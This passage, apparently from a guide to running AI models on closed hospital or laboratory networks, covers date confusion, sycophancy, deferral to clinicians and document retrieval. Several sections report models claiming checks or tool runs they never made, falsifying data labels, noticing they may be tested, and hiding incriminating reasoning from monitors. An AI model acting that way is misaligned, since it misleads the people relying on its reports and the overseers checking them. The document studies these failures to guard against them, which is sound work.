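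In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the year, which it refused to accept. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of tricking it and, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, dismissed his evidence as faked. Once online, it accepted the date and said it had "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

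These reports all go back to Karpathy's own account, so they amount to one observation, but other users have described the same problem. One complains in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2 models treat anything newer than their training data as the future or a typo. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post in an AI newsletter, reports that Gemini 3's reasoning treated a nonfiction text set in 2025 as fiction.

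A model may doubt the current date even when its instructions state it. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user asked Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the 2026 news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". When answering another question, it took the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as a sign that someone was testing it. It usually reached a sensible answer after using a lot of computation to work out whether the date and the news were real.

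Google has since released Gemini 4, and these reports don't show whether it has the same fault. A hospital should still check whichever model it installs for this fault, because a model that treats every date after 2024 as a mistake might change the correct date on a blood test.

Gemini's doubts were unreasonable because every model runs after its training cutoff, usually many months after. The date Karpathy gave was less than eleven months after the cutoff, which is normal for a new release. A date before the cutoff would be suspicious, since the model couldn't have existed yet. In that case the model should say that the computer's clock is probably wrong.

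A computer's clock doesn't need the internet, so even a sealed laptop can put the date in the prompt. An isolated clock can drift, or reset when its battery dies, but the date it gives is still much better than none. The date should come from the site's software rather than from the user, who may be working from old paperwork.

If the prompt gives no date, the model should not assume that it is still the month of its cutoff. In the earlier example of a site with half-yearly transfers, staff used the model from eight to fourteen months after its cutoff. A guess of eleven months would be off by at most three, while assuming that no time had passed would be off by at least eight. If someone asks what year it is, the model can give a guess that allows for the time since its cutoff, as long as it calls it an estimate.

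The model shouldn't rely on a guess at today's date when the exact date matters. Suppose a pharmacist asks in December 2026 whether a vial that expires in March 2026 is still usable. A model that assumes it is 2025 will wrongly answer yes. It should instead write, "It's usable until the end of March 2026, so please check that against today's date."

### Taking the user's word for it

A model that accepted whatever users said would have been right about Maduro's capture and Karpathy's date, but it would also accept many false claims. Fake photographs of the capture spread alongside the real news, and EBU Spotlight used a watermark detector to show that some came from Google's AI tools. A user could have made a true claim about the capture and attached a fake picture as proof.

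Chat models tend to agree with users too readily. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because of its sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On OpenAI's test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking. But sycophancy includes both flattery and agreement, so these scores don't measure how often a model accepts a false report.

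AbstentionBench is a little more relevant. It includes some questions that a model should decline to answer because they are ill-posed, lack necessary information or have no answer. OpenAI used it to test how its models handle false premises, among other things. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%.

A model can avoid both denying and blindly accepting a user's claim by working out what follows if the claim is true and what follows if it is false, then considering whether the difference matters.

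Suppose the colleague reports that the new guideline lowers the maximum dose of protamine from 50 mg to 40 mg. At the usual 1 mg per 100 units of heparin, a patient who has just received 3,500 units needs about 35 mg. That is below both limits, so the model can state the dose with its usual flag and add that the reported change makes no difference to this patient.

A patient who has received 4,500 units needs about 45 mg, which only the old limit allows. The model should now give both results and say that the choice depends on the current guideline. It shouldn't pick 40 mg just because that looks more cautious, since too little protamine could leave a bleeding patient with heparin still active.

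If the pharmacist later asks for a note for the patient's record, the model should still write "according to a colleague; guideline not checked" in it. Otherwise, the next reader will mistake the colleague's remark for an established rule.

### Checks that never ran

Unconfirmed statements can come from the model as well as the user, because a model can invent an account of its own work. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 by generating conversations automatically and using its analysis tool, Docent, to look for false statements in them. According to a summary on the developer site SegmentFault, o3 often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, including using a tool to run code.

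o3 once claimed to have timed some code outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. It specified a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, gave the versions of macOS and Python, and said no other heavy programs were running. In another conversation, about generating a random prime number, it claimed actions it hadn't taken and then made excuses for its errors. Transluce found similar behaviour in o1 and o3-mini.

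Details such as the Python version usually make a report more believable, because a person who remembers them has probably run the code. A language model can write a plausible version number as easily as any other text, so these details aren't evidence that it ran anything.

In a related case, Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks they cannot do, and that the reasoning of models such as o3-mini often shows that the deception is intentional. A false result misleads the pharmacist who receives it, whether or not anything like an intention was behind it.

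OpenAI tested for such behaviour before releasing GPT-5. In one test, the model needed a browsing tool that was switched off or returned error codes. In another, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, before asking the model the questions. A third test gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. The table shows the share of answers that misrepresented what the model had done or reasoned.

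| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The figures for o3 matter particularly because Los Alamos runs the model on a network with no web search. The laboratory's instructions and software may reduce the problem, and its staff probably don't often ask about missing charts. But if those instructions suggest that the model can browse, the first test fairly represents its situation.

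OpenAI also used a second program to read the models' reasoning in real conversations and flag signs of deception. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On examples with known labels, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases, so its false alarms and misses roughly cancel out. At 2.1%, a hospital that gets 1,000 answers a day would receive about 21 deceptive ones, although some of the deceptions OpenAI counted were minor.

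### The newer models

The improvement hasn't been steady. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 made up answers about missing images more than half the time. OpenAI may have changed the questions since the GPT-5 test, but a hospital can't assume that a newer model will be more honest about a missing file.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card includes a test for another kind of false check, found in GPT-5.1 and called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". If the name is accurate, the model did call a tool, but not one that could support its claims. To make this detectable, a log has to include what the model sent to each tool and what came back, not just the number of calls.

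GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at disclosing what it couldn't do or check. OpenAI gave both models tasks that would normally require search, but made the search tool unavailable. Sol's final message failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra's. In coding tasks, Sol made four times as many misleading statements about completed actions, tool access, verification and background work. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so both models should make such statements less often in ordinary use.

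Astra's reports still need checking. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 13.6% of them for milder misbehaviour, often overstated confidence or an exaggerated claim of success. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.5%.

Another result suggests that explaining to a model why accuracy matters may help. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. However, in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much Astra reasoned, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

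Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch false reports. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A site should therefore check the model's statements against the software's log instead of relying on the model's reasoning.

### Why a model claims to have checked

The leading explanation for why models report checks they never ran is that training can reward a convincing report of a check as much as actually running it. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to trick fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

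Suppose a grader sees only the final answer. "I couldn't run the code" earns 0.3 points, while a false claim that the code ran successfully earns 1 point if it fools the grader and 0 otherwise. The false claim earns more on average if the grader catches it less than 70% of the time. If the honest answer earned the full point when the task was impossible, the false claim could never earn more. OpenAI used the same logic with GPT-5, giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

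Imitation is probably one reason models report checks they never ran. Programmers who post benchmark results online often list their laptop, operating system and Python version, so a model trained on thousands of such posts tends to give a similar list when someone asks how it timed some code. A model trained to use tools may also keep writing as if it had them after a site has switched them off.

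Transluce suggested another cause, which is that o3 doesn't keep its private reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. If a user asks how it got an earlier answer, it has the answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it makes up a plausible method. Halstead and Westover suspect deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, but they also propose other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

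These explanations are compatible, and none of the published tests separates them. Rewards probably matter a good deal, because gpt-5-thinking did much better than o3 after OpenAI rewarded honest admissions, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### What the model should write

When a model hasn't checked something that matters, it should say so, avoid wording that implies it did, and state what would settle the question. The table applies this to some common situations on a closed network.

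| Situation | Avoid | Better |
|---|---|---|
| A user mentions an event after the cutoff | "That didn't happen." | "My information ends in June 2026, so I can't confirm that or rule it out. The publisher's notice would settle it." |
| A user asks for a second look at a dose | "I've double-checked it." | "I worked it out again and got 35 mg. A calculator or a colleague would be a separate check." |
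| A user mentions an attachment that isn't there | "The report looks normal." | "I don't see a report here. Please attach it or paste in the text." |
| The software fetched two letters from a long record | "I went through the record." | "I read the letters of 4 May and 19 May. There may be others." |
| A user asks for a tested script | "I tested it, and it works." | "I haven't run this. Running it on the sample file would show whether it works." |

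Some phrases imply a check without stating one. "The current guideline recommends" suggests that someone has looked at the current guideline, whereas "As of February, the guideline recommended" doesn't. A page number suggests that someone opened the book, so a model that recalls such a reference from training should mark it "from memory".

A model can also fail to read a file that is present. A reader who commented on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* had corrected the errors in a document and pasted it in again, but Gemini insisted the errors were still there. Anthropic tells Claude to check for itself whether a file is present, since the user may have forgotten to upload it. The model should also quote the line it is criticising, so the user can see at once if it is working from the old version.

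A model can also be wrong about what it can't do. If the hospital's model can fetch patient records, saying "I don't have access to the record" is as false as saying "I went through the record" when it hasn't. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 allow it to say that it lacks access to something only after it has searched its list of tools. A closed site can help by listing the working tools in its standing instructions and stating that web search isn't one of them.

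## When should the model leave the decision to a human?

When a model can't check a claim, it makes sense to let a person decide what to do if that person is likely enough to get it right and the answer is worth their time.

Both conditions fit into a short rule. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer, r the cost of a human review, and h the chance that the human gets the case wrong. If the model answers, the expected cost is

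(1 − p) × C

If it defers, the hospital pays for the review, and the human may still be wrong:

r + h × C

Deferring is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is greater than r + h × C, which means when

p < 1 − h − r/C

Suppose a hospital counts a wrong answer as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the model should defer whenever p, its probability of being right, is below 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. If the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.68.

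The pharmacist's question about the heparin guideline can fall between these two thresholds. If people are 20 times as likely to ask about a change when there has been one, the earlier 1.7% chance that the guideline changed last month rises to about 26%, leaving a 74% chance that the old version is still current. The expected loss is then 26 if the model relies on the old version and 7 if it asks a senior clinician who can open the current guideline. It is 32 if the model asks a colleague on the night shift who has no more access to the guideline than the model does and is wrong 30% of the time. If only that colleague is available, the model should give the old recommendation with its date and not ask the colleague.

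h should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the model defers, which are usually the hard ones. This rate can be high even for experts. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts' first diagnoses were wrong in 38 of 200 cases, or 19%. Using that rate as h would put the threshold at 0.79. The experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where a model disagreed with them, but in only 10 of the 158 where it agreed. The model had their diagnoses as input, so it wasn't an independent second opinion, but its disagreement was still a good reason to ask another doctor.

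The rule also ignores who is responsible for the decision. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors have no legal duty to follow an AI system just because it is more accurate on average. The doctor keeps discretion unless the system also has lawful approval, the institution's endorsement, clear relevance to the case and an output the doctor can interpret. A hospital may therefore need a clinician's signature even where the calculation favours the model.

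### A diagnostic agent that defers half its cases

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral with open-weight models on local servers. One model acted as the doctor and another as the patient. The doctor model asked questions and requested examination findings, blood tests and radiology reports. It had up to ten turns to submit a single diagnosis with its reasoning.

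The main test, MIRA-v2, simulates the early assessment of 551 emergency patients, each with one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Qwen-3.5 was the most accurate of the four open-weight models, at 90.04%. GPT-5.2, running in the cloud, reached 90.7%. On a second test, with 2,400 patients and four abdominal conditions, Qwen-3.5 got 83.8% right.

To decide which cases to defer, the researchers had the agent diagnose each case five times and checked whether the diagnoses agreed, much as semantic entropy does with repeated answers. Their software turned each diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the similarity of all ten pairs. A score of 1 means the diagnoses were effectively identical. If the score was at least 0.90, the agent's diagnosis stood. Otherwise, the case went to a clinician.

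At that threshold, the agent kept 49.4% of the cases and got 98.9% of them right. That result comes from the same test as the 90.04%, MIRA-v2, but from a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the two figures don't show a before and after. GLM-4.5-Air's results were:

| Cases | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 272 | 269 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Deferred to a clinician | 279 | 230 | 49 | 82.4% |
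| All | 551 | 499 | 52 | 90.6% |

Deferral sent clinicians 49 of the 52 cases that the agent had got wrong, along with 230 that it had got right. Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on how well clinicians would do on these cases, which the study didn't measure. With the costs used above, the total is 5,200 if the agent decides every case. Deferring the 279 cases changes the total to 2,253 if clinicians are wrong on 5% of them, or 6,159 if they are wrong on 19%, including the agent's three remaining errors. Deferral at this threshold lowers the total cost only if clinicians are wrong on fewer than about 16% of the cases they receive.

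Token probabilities were a weaker basis for deciding when to defer. With a cut-off of 0.98, the agent kept only 22.5% of cases and was right on 97.6% of those.

The difference was larger when information was missing, which is the usual problem at a closed site. When the researchers removed the medical history from the simulated patient's instructions, the patient had to invent its symptoms, and the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The agent's diagnoses also agreed much less from run to run, so more of them would have gone to a clinician under the same threshold. Its token probabilities and use of hedges changed much less, and for pneumonia it sounded more certain even though it was wrong more often.

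More runs left fewer errors among the cases the agent kept, but used more computation. At the same threshold, three runs left seven errors, five left three, and ten left one. Five runs used about five times as much computation as one. The researchers also let the agent consult a second model, trained on medical text, that criticised its list of possible diagnoses. Overall accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.1%, so this critic was no substitute for a human reviewer.

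### Old records from one hospital

The patients in both main tests came from MIMIC-IV, which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Other hospitals have different patients, and their staff write notes differently. All the tests were also simulations based on past cases, so they can't show how long deferred patients would wait or whether doctors would stop paying attention to the cases the agent kept.

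Some of the diagnoses counted as the agent's errors may have been correct. In one case, it repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small pouches of fat on the bowel, which matched the radiology report. The record listed diverticulitis because the hospital's coding system had no code for the rarer condition. Doctors reviewed 181 cases and, in 4.4% of them, judged the agent's diagnosis valid even though it differed from the record.

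The tests were easier than an emergency department in other ways. The main test included only seven conditions, and the researchers left out 23 patients with pancreatic cancer, partly because diagnosing it depends on images that the agent couldn't see. Three errors in 272 cases are also consistent with a true error rate between about 0.4% and 3.2%.

VivaBench, a broader test of 990 cases from published reports in ten groups of specialties, gave worse results. Qwen-3.5 got 72.2% of the cases right. At the strictest threshold that helped, the agent kept 32.0% of the cases and got 89.9% of those right. Some of the remaining errors were stable because the agent settled on a familiar explanation, such as blaming a patient's high calcium on multiple myeloma when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. Others were reasonable first diagnoses that later tests overturned.

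The 0.90 threshold doesn't carry over to other systems. When Zhang and colleagues switched to different software for comparing diagnoses, a threshold of 0.85 kept 73.9% of the cases instead of 62.6%, with no gain in accuracy. A hospital therefore has to set and test its threshold on its own cases. It should also check the results by age, because the agent was less accurate for older patients and the researchers couldn't tell why.

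### Learning where clinicians do better

The agent in that study deferred when its diagnoses disagreed, whether or not a clinician was likely to do better. CoDoC, a system for medical images (Google DeepMind, 2023), also considers whether a clinician is likely to do better. For each past image, its developers supply a diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis. CoDoC learns at which confidence scores the clinicians were more reliable than the AI, and defers new cases with those scores to a clinician.

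On breast scans from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure of two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it helped with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. Both tests again used past images, and Google DeepMind called the settings hypothetical.

CoDoC needs a record of what clinicians decided and whether they were right. Screening programmes keep such records, but few hospital pharmacies have them for the questions their staff ask a chatbot. A pharmacy could start with a rough estimate of h for each kind of question and correct the estimate as it reviews more cases.

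*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes software that chooses between the AI's prediction, a human working alone and a human with the AI's guidance. It picks the option with the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and the burden of deferral, which can differ from case to case. Guidance can lower h if it reminds the reviewer of something they missed, and raise it if the reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion. A pharmacist checking a dose should perhaps work it out before seeing the model's figure.

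### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Some systems leave every decision to a clinician and interrupt only when something looks wrong. AI Consult, which the clinic network Penda Health uses in Nairobi, reads the notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red rating. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes an example in which a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

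Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a decision support tool in a randomised trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o in the cloud, so this wasn't a closed site, but staff anywhere can ignore an alert. Of the 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, 52 had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the results slightly favoured the tool, but chance could easily explain the difference.

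The clinicians with the tool did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

The panel may have missed reasons the clinicians hadn't written down. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a low h just because a qualified person receives the case. A site should measure how often its reviewers reach the right decision after an alert.

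### When there is no expert to ask

Astronauts on the way to Mars may have no doctor on board and no working link to one on Earth. For such missions, NASA and Google built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant to help a designated crew medical officer or flight surgeon diagnose and treat the crew (Kelly, 2025, *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*). Google tested it with a type of practical exam used for medical students and reported promising results, though Kelly gives no error rate.

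The first version of the medical assistant ran in Google's cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post, so a crew that had lost contact with Earth couldn't have used it. By June 2026, NASA was testing an offline version, as Tarre (2026) reported in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*. It runs on a ground-based copy of a computer aboard the International Space Station, according to Red Hat, which makes the software that runs the models.

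The rule still works if r includes the harm done by waiting. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, and the reply takes equally long. Suppose a flight surgeon on Earth is wrong 5% of the time and an error does 100 units of harm. For a rash, waiting for an answer might do 2 units of harm, so the assistant should defer whenever p is below 0.93. For a collapsed lung, waiting might do 60, which lowers the threshold to 0.35. If p is at least that high, the crew should start treatment based on the assistant's best diagnosis and message Earth at the same time.

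If the link is down, the only reviewer is the crew medical officer, who may not be a doctor. In the earlier example, deferring to someone who is wrong 30% of the time has an expected loss of 32. The assistant can improve the officer's review by naming the measurement that would best distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. If an ultrasound scan cuts the officer's error rate to 10% and itself adds 3 to the expected loss, the total falls from 32 to 15. The officer still decides on the treatment, using evidence that neither of them had before the scan.

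NASA and Google have tested a medical robot, as Dille (2026) reports in *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*. The robot takes spoken instructions and has a success rate of 85%, according to *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its makers stress that it will not replace human decision-making, which seems wise given that success rate.

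### Reviewers without clearance or time

On a classified network, the person who knows the answer may not have clearance to see the question. The site could ask a cleared manager to approve the model's answer instead, but a manager who doesn't know the subject can judge little more than how convincing it sounds. The approval would add a delay and make a wrong answer look official.

An engineer working on a confidential device may need to know how a common alloy behaves at high temperature. The alloy's behavior may be public knowledge even though the device isn't, so the model can draft a question that leaves out the device. Someone with the authority to release the question can then decide whether it may go to an outside expert. The model shouldn't make that decision, because a harmless-looking question can reveal what a laboratory is working on.

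Lack of time is a more common problem. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that clinicians are already overloaded and often reluctant to spend time on exchanges with an AI system. But hurrying them can increase the total loss from errors and review time. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 100, and review time is measured on the same scale. If a careful review takes 2 and leaves a 5% error rate, the expected loss from deferring is 7. If a quick glance takes 0.5 and leaves a 15% error rate, it is 15.5.

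A clinic that has time to review only 100 of the 279 deferred cases in Zhang and colleagues' test should start with the cases where a review would prevent the most harm. These won't always be the ones where the agent is least reliable, because doctors may find some of those cases just as hard.

Better software can also reduce the number of deferrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms), but one deferred 69% of patients and the other 36%. The second would require 330 fewer reviews for every 1,000 patients.

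Unnecessary deferrals can also make people review the rest less carefully. Since the agent was right in 82% of the cases it deferred, a good reviewer would agree with it about four times out of five. After a few weeks, some reviewers will probably start to agree without looking, much as doctors learn to click past drug alerts.

### Raising a concern instead of acting

An agent that can change records or place orders has to decide what to do when it suspects something is wrong. Suppose a hospital's agent can cancel prescriptions, and it sees an order for ten times the usual dose of heparin. This may be a typing error, or the patient may be about to have heart surgery on a bypass machine, which requires much more heparin. The agent can't tell which, because it can't see the operating theatre. It should message the prescriber, who can answer in a minute, because cancelling a correct order could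 delay the surgery.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, supports sending the message. Claude usually can't verify what people tell it about themselves or their intentions, and some of them will lie to manipulate it, so Anthropic asks it to consider what would happen if their claims were false. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested than for requested ones, and gives more weight to harm that can't be reversed.

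So a model that can't check its situation should prefer raising a concern or declining to take part over drastic action. If the concern is mistaken, the prescriber can say so. If the model wrongly declines a task, someone else can usually do it. But wrongly cancelling an order may do harm before anyone notices.

The case for asking a human is stronger when dangerous events are rare. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 orders a month, of which 10 are dangerous. It spots nine of these but also wrongly suspects 1% of the others, so it raises about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Cancelling every suspicious order would block about 100 legitimate orders each month to stop nine dangerous ones, while asking the prescribers would require about 109 short conversations.

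Declining can also do harm, and Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. If a model won't calculate a dose because it can't confirm who is asking, it fails a nurse with a bleeding patient. When Claude does hold back, it should at least be open about it. Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule against giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do, and calls it a good rule for people too.

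The model may also report a concern to the wrong person. On a closed network, the user may be the only human it can contact, and if that user is stealing drugs, telling them about the suspicious order achieves little. The hospital can solve this by giving the model another way to report concerns in advance, such as a message queue that the medication safety officer reads.

Someone could also exploit the model's caution and stop it from doing its job by making claims it can't check. Anthropic answers that the model should still use unverified claims to judge how likely each explanation is, and that people who lie to it are partly responsible for the result. A closed site can also remove some of the doubt. In the Brussels hospital, the prompt includes the clinician's name and role, so the model doesn't have to take the user's word for them.

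The hardest objection to leaving the decision to a human is that a cautious model will sometimes be right about a danger, get no reply and let the harm happen. Anthropic accepts this outcome. That seems reasonable at present for a model on a closed network, because the staff can check by walking to the operating theatre or phoning it, and the model can't. The argument becomes weaker as a model gets better information and a record of sound judgment. But a model should never try to check a claim by seeking a connection it wasn't given.

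The current online version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital that runs Qwen can't rely on it, so the hospital has to build the same preference into the agent's permissions. It could let the agent hold a suspicious order for five minutes and page the prescriber, but allow only a pharmacist to cancel the order.

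## Can local documents and checking tools replace search?

A closed site can't give its model web access, but it can give it documents to read and programs to check its work. If a hospital pharmacy's stock rule is in the prompt, the model can report the required number of protamine vials without anyone phoning a colleague. Local documents work better than web search here, because a hospital's own rules are rarely on the web. They are a poorer substitute for outside news, which somebody has to bring into the site.

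### From a folder of files to a checked answer

Most such systems work in four steps:

1. Software extracts the text of the site's documents and cuts it into passages, often a few hundred words long. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores the lists in an index with each document's title, page and date.
2. When the pharmacist asks a question, the small model turns it into numbers too. The software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest, perhaps the nearest five.
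3. The software puts these passages in the prompt and tells the model to answer from them, naming the passage behind each statement.
4. A second program splits the answer into separate claims, compares each with the passages, and marks the ones it can't match.

All of this can run without an outside connection, but the answer can be lost before it reaches the model. In Brussels, the software dropped the tables from the hospital's procedures, so the model would never receive a stock level that appeared only in a table.

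The search also doesn't indicate when it has failed. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast it with a web cache, which reports a miss if it doesn't hold the requested page. A search by meaning always returns its nearest passages, even if the answer is not in the index. If nobody indexed the stock rule, the pharmacist's question will still bring up five passages, perhaps about how to order heparin.

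### Enough, nearly enough, or nothing

The passages can therefore leave the model in three different positions:

| Passages | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| They settle the question | "Keep at least twelve vials of protamine in the main pharmacy." | Give the number and cite the rule |
| They are related but insufficient | "The chief pharmacist sets the minimum stock of each antidote." | Report what the rule does say, and suggest asking the chief pharmacist |
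| There are none on the subject | Five passages about parking permits | Say that the documents don't cover it, and use memory only for facts it could have learned in training |

In *Sufficient Context*, a study done largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

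This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it while the pharmacist waits. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the passages were sufficient 93% of the time. But passages can be sufficient and still be wrong, so a rule with a misprinted number would pass the test.

### How a related passage can make things worse

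One would expect a model with documents to guess less. Joren and colleagues found that it often guesses more. They asked three models the same questions with and without retrieved passages, and counted how often each abstained:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

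Part of that drop is welcome, because the passages also let the models answer more questions correctly. But passages that are related to a question without containing enough to answer it can lead models to answer wrongly. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's open-weight model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient passages may have been harder, since retrieval probably fails more often on hard questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident.

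Passages also often lack enough information to answer the question. This was true for more than half of the questions in one of the study's three sets.

Results with patient records are more mixed. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models for facts that the patient's record didn't contain. With no record, they answered anyway in 32% to 100% of cases. This fell to between 9% and 30% with the full record, and to between 1% and 12% with only the last visit. The models did best with only the last visit, but a site can't cut every record down to that, because other questions depend on older notes. It still has a reason not to fill the prompt with everything the index returns.

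A site that blocks every answer whose passages are insufficient would lose some correct answers, because the large models in Google's study were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Often the model already had the answer in memory, but sometimes the passage supplied one missing link or the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This modestly raised the share of correct answers among the questions the models answered, by up to 2 to 10 percentage points depending on the model and question set. The pharmacist would also want to know which of those answers came from the documents and which from memory.

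### Telling the model to stay within the documents

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer only from the documents and to say so when they don't cover part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on three-part questions much like the pharmacist's, where the documents covered only some of the parts. When the prompt merely supplied the documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did so on 90%. Adding the instruction cut these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama then also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the documents did cover.

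The remaining errors were harder to see, because the models stated things more firmly than the documents did. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". In a hospital, a rule of "usually ten vials" could become a requirement for ten, with a correct citation next to it. The measured rate of these overstatements depended on which model graded the answers. Claude Haiku found them in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger model found them in 17% and 19%. The test had only 30 cases, and one person wrote them all.

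Chen and colleagues got much worse results when they gave 12 open-weight models a similar instruction, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and the best of them, Phi-4, also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient passages, while the smaller Qwen3-14B answered 40.7%.

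The instruction probably worked less well because the passages came closer to an answer. In an example of the kind Chen and colleagues used, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the passages name the director but not the birth year. The form of the reply may also matter. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) made three small models fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". When instructed to abstain if information was lacking, they answered at most 1% of questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. A closed site can easily add such a field, but it should test the instruction on questions that its own files come close to answering.

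Small models that fit on local hardware can also be too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that small open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain even when the passages were sufficient to answer the question. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the model family that the Brussels hospital runs, did so less often, at a rate of 12%.

### Checking the passages before the model answers

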